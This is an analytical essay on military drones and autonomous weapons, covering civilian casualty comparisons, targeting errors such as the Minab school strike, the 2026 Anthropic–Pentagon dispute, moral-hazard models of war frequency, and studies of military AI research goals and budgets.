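In this example, a drone attack is ten times as dangerous to civilians as an attack by crewed aircraft, but crewed aircraft cause nearly twice as many civilian casualties in total. Early news reports that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties confused the rate per attack with the total.

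Lewis attributed part of the gap to drone crews' limited training in avoiding civilian harm. CNA adds that faith in the technology had "lulled operational forces into adopting inadequate targeting procedures". Drones and crewed aircraft may also have flown different missions, a possibility that the political science blog Duck of Minerva raised too. Overlapping categories further weaken the comparison. In Uruzgan, the Predator crew made the crucial mistakes but helicopters fired the missiles, so counting by who fired would put the strike under crewed aircraft.

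Other comparisons are no more conclusive. *Do drones cause fewer civilian casualties than traditional combat?* (Opinio Juris, 2013) cites Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures for about 65 drone strikes in Pakistan between January 2012 and July 2013. The strikes killed at least 308 people, four of whom the bureau counted as civilians. But *Are drones more precise than manned aircraft?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that a drone strike was about 30 times as likely to kill a civilian as a strike by a crewed aircraft. That calculation drew on campaigns in different countries, where the targets and the quality of reporting varied. All these figures depend on deciding who was a civilian, often from a distance.

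These studies examined remotely controlled drones, so the results are not evidence that autonomous weapons would be worse. But they show that a platform with better sensors can be more dangerous in practice, and that a good test result for an autonomous weapon would not establish how many civilians it would harm in a war.

### How well machines recognise targets

Public test results for military target recognition are scarce and mostly old. In 2021 an American general described an experimental Air Force program that seemed accurate until engineers gave it images from a different angle. Its accuracy then fell to about 25 per cent, while its confidence stayed at 90 per cent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one American corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, which fell below 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition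 has improved considerably since, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

Estimates from Ukraine in 2025 show how often drones reach their targets but not how often the software mistakes civilians for soldiers. No armed force seems to have published that error rate for 2025 or 2026. Much of the front line also has few civilians left, so good results there might not carry over to an occupied city.

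Choosing people as targets is harder than choosing tanks. Suppose 20 fighters are hiding among 1,000 civilians, and software correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 99 per cent of the civilians. It will flag 19 fighters and ten civilians, so about a third of the people it flags will be civilians. If a careful analyst then catches eight of the ten errors, two civilians remain flagged. An autonomous weapon would attack all ten civilians unless it had an equally good second check.

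Human approval protects people only if the person approving a target actually checks it. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. It reported that they knew from a sample that about one in ten of these identifications was wrong, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts had to verify targets independently. If the report is accurate, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but the officers' approval added little protection.

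### Anthropic's refusal

Reliability was central to a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model the American military was using. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until the next day to agree.

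Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement later the same day. He called partially autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical for national defence. But he objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without people, and said the company would not knowingly supply a product that put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He also said that fully autonomous weapons could not yet match the judgement of trained troops, and that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable.

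Amodei therefore treated American soldiers' safety and civilians' safety as supporting the same conclusion. It is unclear whether he meant only American civilians, although people living near the targets would be the most exposed. Enemy fighters were not part of his argument.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should have the power to prohibit current models from firing on their own than about whether the models should do so.

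### The strike on the school in Minab

The next day, 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that at least 175 people died, most of them children. President Trump at first blamed Iran, saying of its forces, "They have no accuracy whatsoever" (The Intercept, 2026).

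Within two weeks, a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that normally flies to a location people have chosen before launch. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International found that the building had been inside the base until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told *The Washington Post* that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list (report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

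Reports since then suggest that the error was easy to prevent. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's own targeting software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency". A later account from the Iranian state broadcaster, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), says that American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible.

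There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon chose the school. AI's role earlier in the targeting process is less certain. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reaches the same conclusion from unnamed sources and adds that an internet search could have revealed the school. However, officials have an interest in defending their systems, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still demanding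 the investigation's findings in July.

Supporters of automation can argue that people made the fatal choices in this case and that the relevant warning was available in software. A version of Arkin's governor that locked the missile until someone had rechecked the target might have saved the school. It would have needed only the ability to block attacks, not to select targets. Critics can answer that a more autonomous weapon relying on the same database would have attacked the same building, with fewer people able to notice the mistake.

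Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept that initial imagery is only the start of a targeter's work. Better image recognition would help with that work, but so would requiring an officer to look at a recent photograph.

### Surrender and civilian status

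Critics doubt that machines can make the judgements about people that the law requires. A fighter may raise his hands with a rifle still on his back, and one who is lying still may be unconscious or waiting to shoot. Many insurgents wear no uniform, and a man digging beside a road might be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch.

Soldiers find these cases difficult too. CNA reports that American troops in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed threatening and later turned out to be mentally ill or impaired. A machine could treat every doubtful gesture as surrender and wait, since the worst outcome would be the loss of the machine. That is a good answer for a ground robot that can keep watching, but less convincing for a loitering munition, which cannot take prisoners. Ukraine has publicised cases of Russians surrendering to robots, but a person was normally watching through the camera.

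CNA recommends starting where weapons are unlikely to encounter civilians, such as under water or in air defence against incoming missiles, and moving to harder settings only after learning from the easier ones. This approach closely resembles Canning's and would allow many defensive weapons while delaying those that target people.

### Accountability

Human Rights Watch has argued since 2012 that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to punish for an unlawful killing. A war crime usually requires intent or recklessness. The commander may not have intended or expected the attack, the programmer may have been unable to foresee it, and a machine cannot be meaningfully punished.

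Lewis thinks the risk described in this and other common objections is low in practice, because military weapons operate within a larger process that people control. He is more worried that AI could make targeting decisions opaque. He compares this with "signature strikes", in which American forces attacked people because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were. If a program recommends a target for reasons nobody can reconstruct, an investigator will struggle to say whether the commander was careless to accept the recommendation.

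Machines can also keep better records than people. The United States (2019) told the UN talks that these technologies could make it easier to investigate incidents and report possible violations. A log of what the sensors detected and which rule the software applied would be more reliable than a frightened soldier's memory. But Minab suggests that the main obstacle to accountability may be political. Human control makes accountability possible but does not guarantee it. People seem to have made the important decisions at Minab, and months later the families still had no published findings, let alone a trial.

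### Dignity

The objection from dignity would remain even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians. The ICRC argues that it matters how people die as well as how many, and that a decision to kill should involve a person who can recognise what is at stake. Software that matches someone to a target profile does not understand that it is ending a life. In 2018, Human Rights Watch made a related legal argument from the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The organisation reported that 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban by July 2018.

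The usual reply is that killing with older weapons is no more respectful. An artillery shell cannot identify the people it kills either, and the gunner may never see them. A family would hardly choose the more dignified weapon if it were twice as likely to kill them. This reply is strong when the difference in lives lost is large and well established, but no published evidence yet shows such a difference for weapons that select people as targets.

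The comparison with artillery also leaves out part of the objection. An artillery commander decides to attack a particular place and can be asked why, whereas a weapon that searches for people selects its victims after the commander's decision. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people follows from this concern. The ban would still allow a machine to shoot down the missile heading for a school, and would allow armed forces to use nearly all the decision aids and safety devices in the American paper.

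## Whether lower losses make war more likely or longer

Arguments about protecting soldiers and sparing civilians are mostly about how to fight a given war with fewer casualties. Some critics reply that expected casualties also affect whether a war happens at all. Leaders who expect to lose few soldiers may go to war more often and be slower to stop. A system can therefore reduce casualties in every month of fighting and still raise the total. This objection differs from the complaints about riskless warfare and risk transfer because it would apply even if every attack were lawful and careful.

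In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) trace the objection through a decade of writing on drones. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer, for example, argues that politicians take decisions about war less seriously once they no longer have to send condolence letters. Other critics call this a moral hazard, the insurance term for the tendency of insured people to take more risks because someone else will bear part of the cost.

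### Casualties as a product of three numbers

Let p be the probability that leaders resort to force in a given crisis, d the months of fighting if they do, and r the casualties per month. The expected casualties from the crisis are then:

C = p × d × r

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new unmanned system cuts a force's own losses from 100 to 40 a month but leaves civilian losses at 50 a month. Suppose also that leaders respond by fighting more readily and for longer.

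| | p | d | Own losses a month | Expected own losses | Civilian losses a month | Expected civilian losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 6 | 100 | 120 | 50 | 60 |
| After | 0.3 | 10 | 40 | 120 | 50 | 150 |

The force's own expected losses have not fallen, and expected civilian losses have more than doubled. An official who looked only at the wars that took place would still report a success, because the force's losses per war fell from 600 to 400. The rest of the effect comes from wars that would not otherwise have happened, and no one can identify those from the record of a single campaign.

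If monthly losses fall by a share s, from r to (1 − s) × r, total losses stay at or below the old level only if p × d grows by a factor of no more than 1/(1 − s). For a cut of 60 per cent, the limit is 2.5, which is exactly the growth in the example, from 1.2 to 3. The limit is 1.25 for a cut of 20 per cent and 10 for a cut of 90 per cent.

In the example, s is zero for civilians, so any growth in p × d makes them worse off. If a planner counts soldiers and civilians together, monthly losses fall from 150 to 90, a cut of 40 per cent, and the limit on growth in p × d is a factor of about 1.67. The limit also depends on the baseline. If remote control had already reduced own losses to 40 a month and autonomy then reduced them to 30, the cut due to autonomy would be a quarter, and p × d could grow by no more than a third before that benefit disappeared.

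The formula does not show that p or d will rise, but bargaining theory gives one reason to expect p to rise. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war that would inflict losses equivalent to 20 on each side. Fighting is worth 40 to the stronger state (60 minus 20) and 20 to the weaker (40 minus 20), so both would prefer any deal that gives the stronger state between 40 and 80. If unmanned weapons cut the stronger state's losses to 5, it will refuse anything below 55. A peaceful deal is still possible, but the range has shrunk from 40 points to 25, so a misjudgement by either side is more likely to end in war.

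### How casualties affect support for a war

The argument that lower losses would make wars last longer assumes that casualties help end them. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell sharply with the first casualties, after which it took more and more deaths to produce the same drop.

In the simplest version of this idea, a public turns against a war after a fixed number of casualties, say 600. At 100 a month the war lasts six months, and at 40 a month it lasts 15. The war lasts 2.5 times as long, the break-even factor for a 60 per cent cut, so the force loses as many soldiers in each war as before. Civilian losses rise from 300 to 750 a war. Any increase in p would then raise the force's expected losses above their original level.

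Public support for a war depends on more than the number of casualties. Walsh and Schulzke review research by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who found that Americans tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win. James Burk found that support for the intervention in Somalia had already fallen before the 1993 battle in Mogadishu that killed 18 American soldiers, and that willingness to fight in Lebanon rose after the bombing of the Marine barracks there. William Boettcher and Michael Cobb argue that deaths in Iraq made some Americans want to continue the war so that the dead would not have died in vain. Where that reaction is strong, fewer casualties might make it easier to withdraw.

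### Experiments on drones and support for force

In a CBS and *New York Times* poll from June 2014, 56 per cent of Americans favoured drone strikes against Islamic State and 43 per cent favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. The difference seems to support the critics, but a poll cannot show why people prefer one to the other. Walsh and Schulzke therefore ran experiments in which they randomly varied the description of an attack.

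In one experiment, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults imagined being secretary of defense and chose between pairs of proposed attacks. The attacks differed in weapon, target, objective, chance of success, risk to civilians and the opinion of other countries or organisations. People preferred drones to ground troops, but the difference between drones and crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. Using drones instead of troops affected people's choices less than a good chance of success or a high risk to civilians did.

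Another experiment described a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Among 1,000 representative adults, the odds of giving the attack the strongest support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if 40 per cent of people strongly supported the drone strike, about 32 per cent would strongly support the ground attack. Support again did not differ significantly between drones and crewed aircraft. A second sample of 1,202 people, recruited online, gave similar results.

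People who read about paratroopers expected more military casualties, but not a lower chance of success or more civilian deaths. This suggests that soldiers' safety, rather than a belief that drones are more effective, explains the preference. It also suggests that taking the pilot out of an aircraft changes public support little when the pilot was already fairly safe. Readers in the Yemen experiment learned that the militants probably had no weapons able to attack aeroplanes. Opinion might shift more if the enemy had strong air defences, or if robots replaced infantry.

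Even the gap in support between drones and ground troops may be partly an artefact. People who read that leaders have chosen drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for troops, and so imagine a different conflict from those who read about paratroopers. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) ran three further experiments that gave the weather as the reason for choosing drones or troops, and support for the two no longer differed.

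Walsh and Schulzke also tested for moral hazard directly. They told 1,147 people recruited online about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, again with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half read that the alternatives to American intervention were likely to work, and half that they were not. Good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack, making people roughly 10 to 20 per cent less likely to back the plan. If drones made people careless about using force, good alternatives should have made little difference to support among those who read about a drone strike.

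This is evidence against a strong form of moral hazard. However, the alternatives were to drop weapons to the Iraqi troops or fly in more Iraqi troops, so the choice was between Americans fighting and Iraqis fighting. The result might be different if the alternative were a negotiation that could end the conflict.

Concern for civilians could also restrain a public whose own soldiers are safe. Lawfare describes an earlier experiment in which Walsh compared how about 25 American military casualties, a low chance of success and likely civilian deaths affected support. Civilian deaths seemed to reduce it the most. In a later study, people led to expect few civilian deaths expressed more regret than others when the same number of civilians died. If that holds outside an experiment, a government that advertises precise weapons may face more criticism for each civilian it kills. But this restraint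 depends on the public learning about the deaths, and official counts omit many.

### Wargames about losing a drone

Escalation depends on how a state reacts to losses as well as on how readily it sends forces. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, studied this reaction with 28 participants who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team played American planners after a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three had lost an aircraft and its crew of four.

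None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and fighter escorts for later flights. One participant called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The split is unlikely to be a coincidence, even with only seven teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the teams were going to strike anyway, the chance of all three being assigned to the crewed group would be 1 in 35. In a separate survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They did so even when the crewed aircraft's pilot survived, so the difference does not depend entirely on a death. However, the participants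 were soldiers, not elected leaders, and a wargame cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis.

Some real cases fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump emphasised that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

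The same restraint may encourage states to take more risks. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) also used surveys and wargames to study the initial decision to send forces. He concluded that the spread of drones would lead to more frequent military confrontations, but these would be unlikely to escalate. Rivals may also be more willing to fire. In a further wargame of his, players were readier to shoot down an intruding drone than a crewed aircraft.

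If p is the probability of a war rather than of any use of force, these effects change p in opposite directions, because p is then the probability of a clash multiplied by the probability that the clash becomes a war. Suppose that in 100 crises, crewed aircraft lead to 20 clashes, and half of them become wars, for a total of ten. If drones doubled the number of clashes to 40 but only one in five became a war, there would be eight wars. With twice as many clashes, drones reduce the number of wars only if they more than halve the chance of escalation. The wargames indicate the direction of each effect but are too small to establish its size.

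A state that loses a drone has a reason for restraint that does not apply when a drone has killed its people. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded by attacking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### From public opinion to leaders' decisions

Public opinion is only one influence on a leader's decision to go to war. According to Walsh and Schulzke, over 70 per cent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although it required a large ground force. With support that high, a weapon that raised it slightly could not have changed the decision. Such a weapon could matter when opinion is closely divided, or in a small operation that would not justify the loss of a single soldier.

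Surveys could also underestimate the effect of lower losses on leaders. Several researchers have found that American politicians and officers think the public is less tolerant of casualties than it really is. A president who wrongly believes that ten deaths would ruin an intervention may be far more attracted to drones than voters are. The experiments covered starting or approving an attack, so they provide almost no evidence about the length of a war.

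The American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia offer some evidence of what leaders do when their own side's losses are low. President George W. Bush sharply increased the pace of strikes in 2008. Barack Obama, who had promised to withdraw troops from Iraq, greatly expanded the strikes in his first term, and Congress raised few objections. This is what the critics would predict, but whether the strikes raised total casualties depends on whether the two presidents would otherwise have sent ground forces or done nothing.

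Walsh and Schulzke compare civilian deaths from these strikes with those in Iraq. Critics put deaths from the strikes at up to 800, though some estimates are much higher, while the US military estimated that about 66,000 civilians were killed in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. The comparison shows how much deadlier an occupation can be, but it is little help in judging drones as a substitute for one, because insurgents and militias killed many of the civilians in Iraq and nobody had seriously proposed occupying Yemen.

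### Public attitudes to autonomy

All these experiments varied whether people were on board or on the ground. Autonomy could affect opinion differently, because the public may value a pilot's safety and still dislike a machine choosing whom to kill. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated, on a scale from one to seven, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

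The least popular use in every country was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Its average rating fell below the midpoint of four only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People who objected in principle to machines making decisions about life and death were more opposed to this use than others were, but no more opposed to military AI in general. Support for the six uses as a whole was most strongly associated with a belief that AI benefits society, and was also higher among people who viewed military force more favourably.

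A leader might therefore lose some support by using autonomous weapons rather than remotely controlled ones, which would partly offset any support gained by putting fewer soldiers at risk. But people can find a weapon appropriate without wanting a war. Someone might approve of an automatic defence for Taiwan and oppose every intervention abroad. The six uses also involved different tasks, from planning evacuation routes to destroying enemy units, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of autonomy. A better test would describe the same attack by an uncrewed aircraft, with the same expected casualties, and vary only whether a person or a program selects the target.

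Autonomy might also prolong wars without changing anyone's opinion. An army that needs fewer operators for each machine can keep fighting when it would otherwise have run short of people, which would raise d even if the public never noticed the change.

### Deterrence and justified interventions

Lower losses can also prevent wars. A threat to defend an ally is more credible if carrying it out would mean losing few lives, and opponents of the United States have often doubted its willingness to accept losses. Walsh and Schulzke report that during a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, a Chinese official said of America's recent interventions, "you don't have the will". If unmanned systems removed that doubt and halved p in the example from its original 0.2 to 0.1, expected own losses would fall from 120 to 40 and expected civilian losses from 60 to 50, even with wars lasting ten months.

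Drones may also deter surprise attacks. Lin-Greenberg describes an argument by Thomas Mahnken and colleagues that constant surveillance makes such attacks less attractive by revealing preparations early enough for the defender to respond. This kind of deterrence needs cameras but does not depend on autonomous weapons.

Unmanned systems can also weaken deterrence, however. Low losses make an aggressor's threats more credible too, and the mild reactions in the wargames are another reason to expect an unmanned tripwire to deter less than soldiers would. The case that unmanned systems strengthen deterrence is therefore strongest when a state keeps some of its own people in the area and uses machines to make its defence more effective.

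Supporters also point out that some wars are worth fighting. After the deaths in Mogadishu, the United States was reluctant to send troops to Africa, and a few months later it did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least half a million people. If fear of losses prevents interventions that could stop such killing, a higher probability of going to war is a benefit.

The formula leaves this out because it counts only casualties in wars that leaders choose to fight. Let h be the number of casualties that would occur if they stayed out, and suppose that intervening would prevent all of them. The expected total is p × d × r + (1 − p) × h, where r now includes soldiers and civilians. In the invented example, a war causes 900 casualties both before the new system (six months at 150) and after it (ten months at 90). Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore increases the total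 if h is below 900 and reduces it if h is higher. In a genocide, h would be far above 900, so more frequent intervention would reduce the total. For a minor threat, where h might be 50, it would add about 85 casualties per crisis.

The reply works only if machines can rescue people. In Rwanda, militias killed many of their victims with machetes, in villages and at roadblocks across the country. Drones could have found some of the roadblocks and attacked the men running them, but sheltering the people who fled would probably still have required soldiers.

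### Opponents with the same systems, or with softer targets

The example also assumed that monthly losses would stay at 40, which depends on the opponent. About 100 countries now have access to military drones, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025). If leaders go to war expecting to lose 40 soldiers a month, but the other side's drones raise the figure to 80, then with p at 0.3 and d at ten, expected own losses are 240. That is twice what they were before either side had the system.

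In the bargaining example, the range of acceptable deals narrows further if both states have autonomous systems. If the weaker state's costs of war also fall to 5, it will concede no more than 65, while the stronger state still demands at least 55. That leaves a range 10 points wide, compared with 40 originally. A state that expects its rival to catch up may be tempted to fight before it does.

In 2020, Azerbaijan used armed drones and loitering munitions to destroy many Armenian tanks and air defences in Nagorno-Karabakh, where there had been little large-scale fighting since 1994. It still reported about 2,900 of its own soldiers killed in 44 days. Drones may have made the likely losses from an offensive seem acceptable, but Azerbaijan also had a larger military budget than Armenia, Turkish support and a long-standing aim of recovering the territory.

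Fear of falling behind can add to the pressure to build such systems. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who considered AI dangerous to oppose its military use, but found them slightly more supportive. The researchers suggest this may be because these people expect rival states to develop military AI anyway.

A weaker opponent that cannot build comparable systems or reach the soldiers who operate them may attack civilians instead. Walsh and Schulzke cite writers who fear that drones will push such opponents towards terrorism. In the invented example, if attacks at home injured or killed 60 of the country's own civilians a month, its losses would return to 100 a month. Because its wars would also be longer and more frequent, it would expect 300 losses in total, compared with 120 at the start.

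Drone strikes may also prolong the conflicts they are part of. David Kilcullen, a former adviser to General David Petraeus, and Andrew Exum, an army veteran, argued that strikes anger the surrounding population and make it less willing to cooperate. Michael Boyle argues that strikes in countries such as Yemen and Pakistan weakened governments already struggling against insurgents by showing how little control they had. Defenders, including Obama in 2013, reply that the strikes prevented attacks by killing experienced commanders and bomb-makers. Both effects are plausible, and they would change d in opposite directions.

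Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in 2010, told the court that American drone strikes were among his reasons. His statement is evidence of one man's motive, not of a general effect. Al-Qaeda attacked civilian targets in New York in September 2001, before the United States carried out its first armed drone strike.

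## How outside analysts assess the stated goals

Analysts outside government have tried to check whether forces that promise fewer casualties act on that promise. This is easier than studying the wars that cheaper or safer weapons might one day start, which nobody can observe. Analysts have classified public statements, read budgets and calls for research, compared rules with practice, and counted deaths. The results often conflict. Scientists may never mention soldiers' lives even though saving them is almost their funder's only concern, and an army may buy a vehicle purely to save lives and find that it saves few.

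### Coding public statements

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice surveyed projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can reason across a wide range of subjects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72, mostly through searches of papers, websites, and company and software databases between June and September 2020. Few of the projects have any known link to weapons, but the surveys recorded both military connections and stated goals, so readers can compare how projects with and without military backing describe their purpose.

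The researchers read what each project had published and sorted it into categories, a method social scientists call coding. The 2020 survey has six categories of goal: benefiting humanity as a whole, advancing knowledge, making a profit, helping animals, helping ecosystems, and benefiting advanced beings such as the AI itself. The researchers counted a goal only if the project or its team had stated it explicitly, and disregarded context and anything said by related bodies, such as a parent organisation. No project gave military advantage as a goal, though earlier writers had worried that governments would pursue AGI for that purpose.

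Nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military connections. The stated goal of eight was to advance knowledge, and that of the ninth, a Texas company's project called Cyc, was to benefit humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that these goals come mainly from the projects and their host institutions, not from the militaries connected to them. That conclusion may be true, but the coding rule made it almost inevitable by excluding whatever the militaries said about the work. If an Army office had funded a project to protect soldiers, that reason would appear in the results only if the scientists repeated it.

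Counting only explicitly stated goals can miss a lot, as the survey's figures on profit show. Of 45 projects at for-profit companies, only three had a stated goal of making money. Three others rejected profit as a goal, and the rest were silent or discussed customers and products without naming profit as the aim. If companies so rarely state that they want profit, the absence of military advantage from the list is weak evidence that nobody wanted it.

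The figure of nine is also a minimum, because the researchers ruled out military connections for two projects and could not tell either way for the other 61. However, they defined a connection broadly, counting one Chinese centre because its researchers had written a paper with a military medical academy. OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the four largest projects in 2020, were not among the nine, but in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind.

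### What the coding rule hides about Soar

Soar, which dates from 1981, is a general design for software that reasons and solves problems. John Laird leads the work at the University of Michigan. The 2020 survey classified Soar's goal as advancing knowledge, because the project's website described an investigation into "an approximation of complete rationality". The website's acknowledgements also include the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon.

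SoarTech, a company spun off from the project, describes the purpose of such software in more military terms. It advertises networks of unmanned systems that let military personnel "project force without risking a single human life". It has also worked as a subcontractor on DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, developing autonomous behaviour for aircraft on offensive and defensive missions.

The survey lists SoarTech as one of Soar's two lead institutions and notes that the company advertises military applications heavily, yet Soar's only coded goal is intellectual. The slogan is undated, so the coders may never have seen it. If they had, their decision on whether Soar has a casualty-reduction goal would have depended on whether they treated the company as part of the project or as a related body. Both readings are reasonable. The slogan is also a poor statement of such a goal, because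 projecting force usually puts somebody's life at risk, so the "single human life" must belong to the side that owns the machines.

Neither survey helps much in finding military projects that aim to reduce casualties. In 2020 the researchers recoded the 45 projects from 2017 under their new rules. Ten had military connections. Of the full set, 23 aimed to advance knowledge, 19 aimed to benefit humanity and ten had no identifiable goal, with some projects counted more than once. A few had other goals, but none of the categories concerned casualties. An individual entry might still mention soldiers' safety, but the totals would not show it. A coder would also have had trouble classifying such a goal, since protecting one army's soldiers is not the same as benefiting humanity as a whole. Neither survey lists the Army Research Laboratory's SS-RICS robot controller among its active projects.

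### Reading research budgets

Budgets are usually better evidence of priorities than slogans, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined American research budget documents for the 2020 fiscal year in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020). Their sample covered the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and DARPA, but only basic, applied and advanced research, the stages before the military develops a particular weapon for use.

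The study assessed how this research might improve seven military capabilities: speed, precision, coordination, reach, persistence, lethality and endurance. It then considered the effects on deterrence, success in battle and cooperation with allies. Protecting soldiers is not one of the seven, but the study's opening sentence lists supporting and protecting service members among the Pentagon's aims for AI, and a later passage mentions less exposure to dangerous missions as a benefit of pairing people with machines.

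Konaev and colleagues sort the research into seven categories. They place automated resupply and casualty evacuation under endurance, which they define as withstanding attack and harsh conditions for long enough to complete a mission. Under that definition, an evacuation robot is valuable because it helps the unit keep fighting, but an analyst who started with a category for lives saved would have put the same robot in it. The study therefore does not show what share of the research money was meant to reduce casualties, and the lack of such a category does not mean the share was zero.

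It also found that most of the research programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention safety or security attributes such as robustness, reliability or trustworthiness. This bears on casualties because weapon software that is unreliable in conditions its designers did not expect can cause accidental deaths, as in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. Engineers may test for reliability without saying so in a budget document, but an agency that treated accidental deaths as a central problem would probably have mentioned reliability more often.

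The study also quotes the Pentagon's 2021 budget request, which sought $1.7 billion for autonomy to improve "speed of maneuver and lethality in contested environments" and teamwork between people and machines, and $800 million for AI. These figures predate the full-scale war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's recent push for cheap drones. They also show only what the Pentagon wanted to develop, and Konaev and colleagues warn that many of the projects would never reach the field.

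### Reading calls for research

A call for proposals is more detailed than a budget line because the agency has to explain to scientists what problem it wants them to solve. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) began with 46,175 American government calls published between late 2007 and late 2023. They kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then the 7,187 of those in PDF format.

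There were too many documents to read closely, so the researchers built a searchable database, used software to group calls that the department reissued every year or so, and trained a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They then chose documents to read in full, including three long-running programmes of basic research and a selection from 101 DARPA results for the search term "AI", dated from 2010 to 2023. Widder and colleagues describe the reading as indicative and do not claim to have measured how often each goal occurs.

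Outside analysts found three main themes in the DARPA calls: awareness of the battlefield, teams of people and machines, and spreading the work of finding and attacking targets across many platforms. In a 2019 call, DARPA sought technologies that would give American forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". Soldiers' safety appears too, but less prominently. A 2022 call for more trustworthy autonomous systems listed three benefits: a faster pace of operations, less mental work for soldiers, and "increased standoff for improved warfighter safety". Standoff means distance from the enemy, which remote control can also provide.

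Analysts can find changes in a programme's stated goals by comparing its documents over many years. In 2016, one fellowship scheme's section on neuroscience sought brain-machine interfaces that might help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. Later versions sought interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems and no longer included the medical aim. The department may have moved the medical work to another programme, so the change does not prove that it lost interest in injured soldiers, but it does show that research on a technology can continue after a humane reason originally given for it has been dropped.

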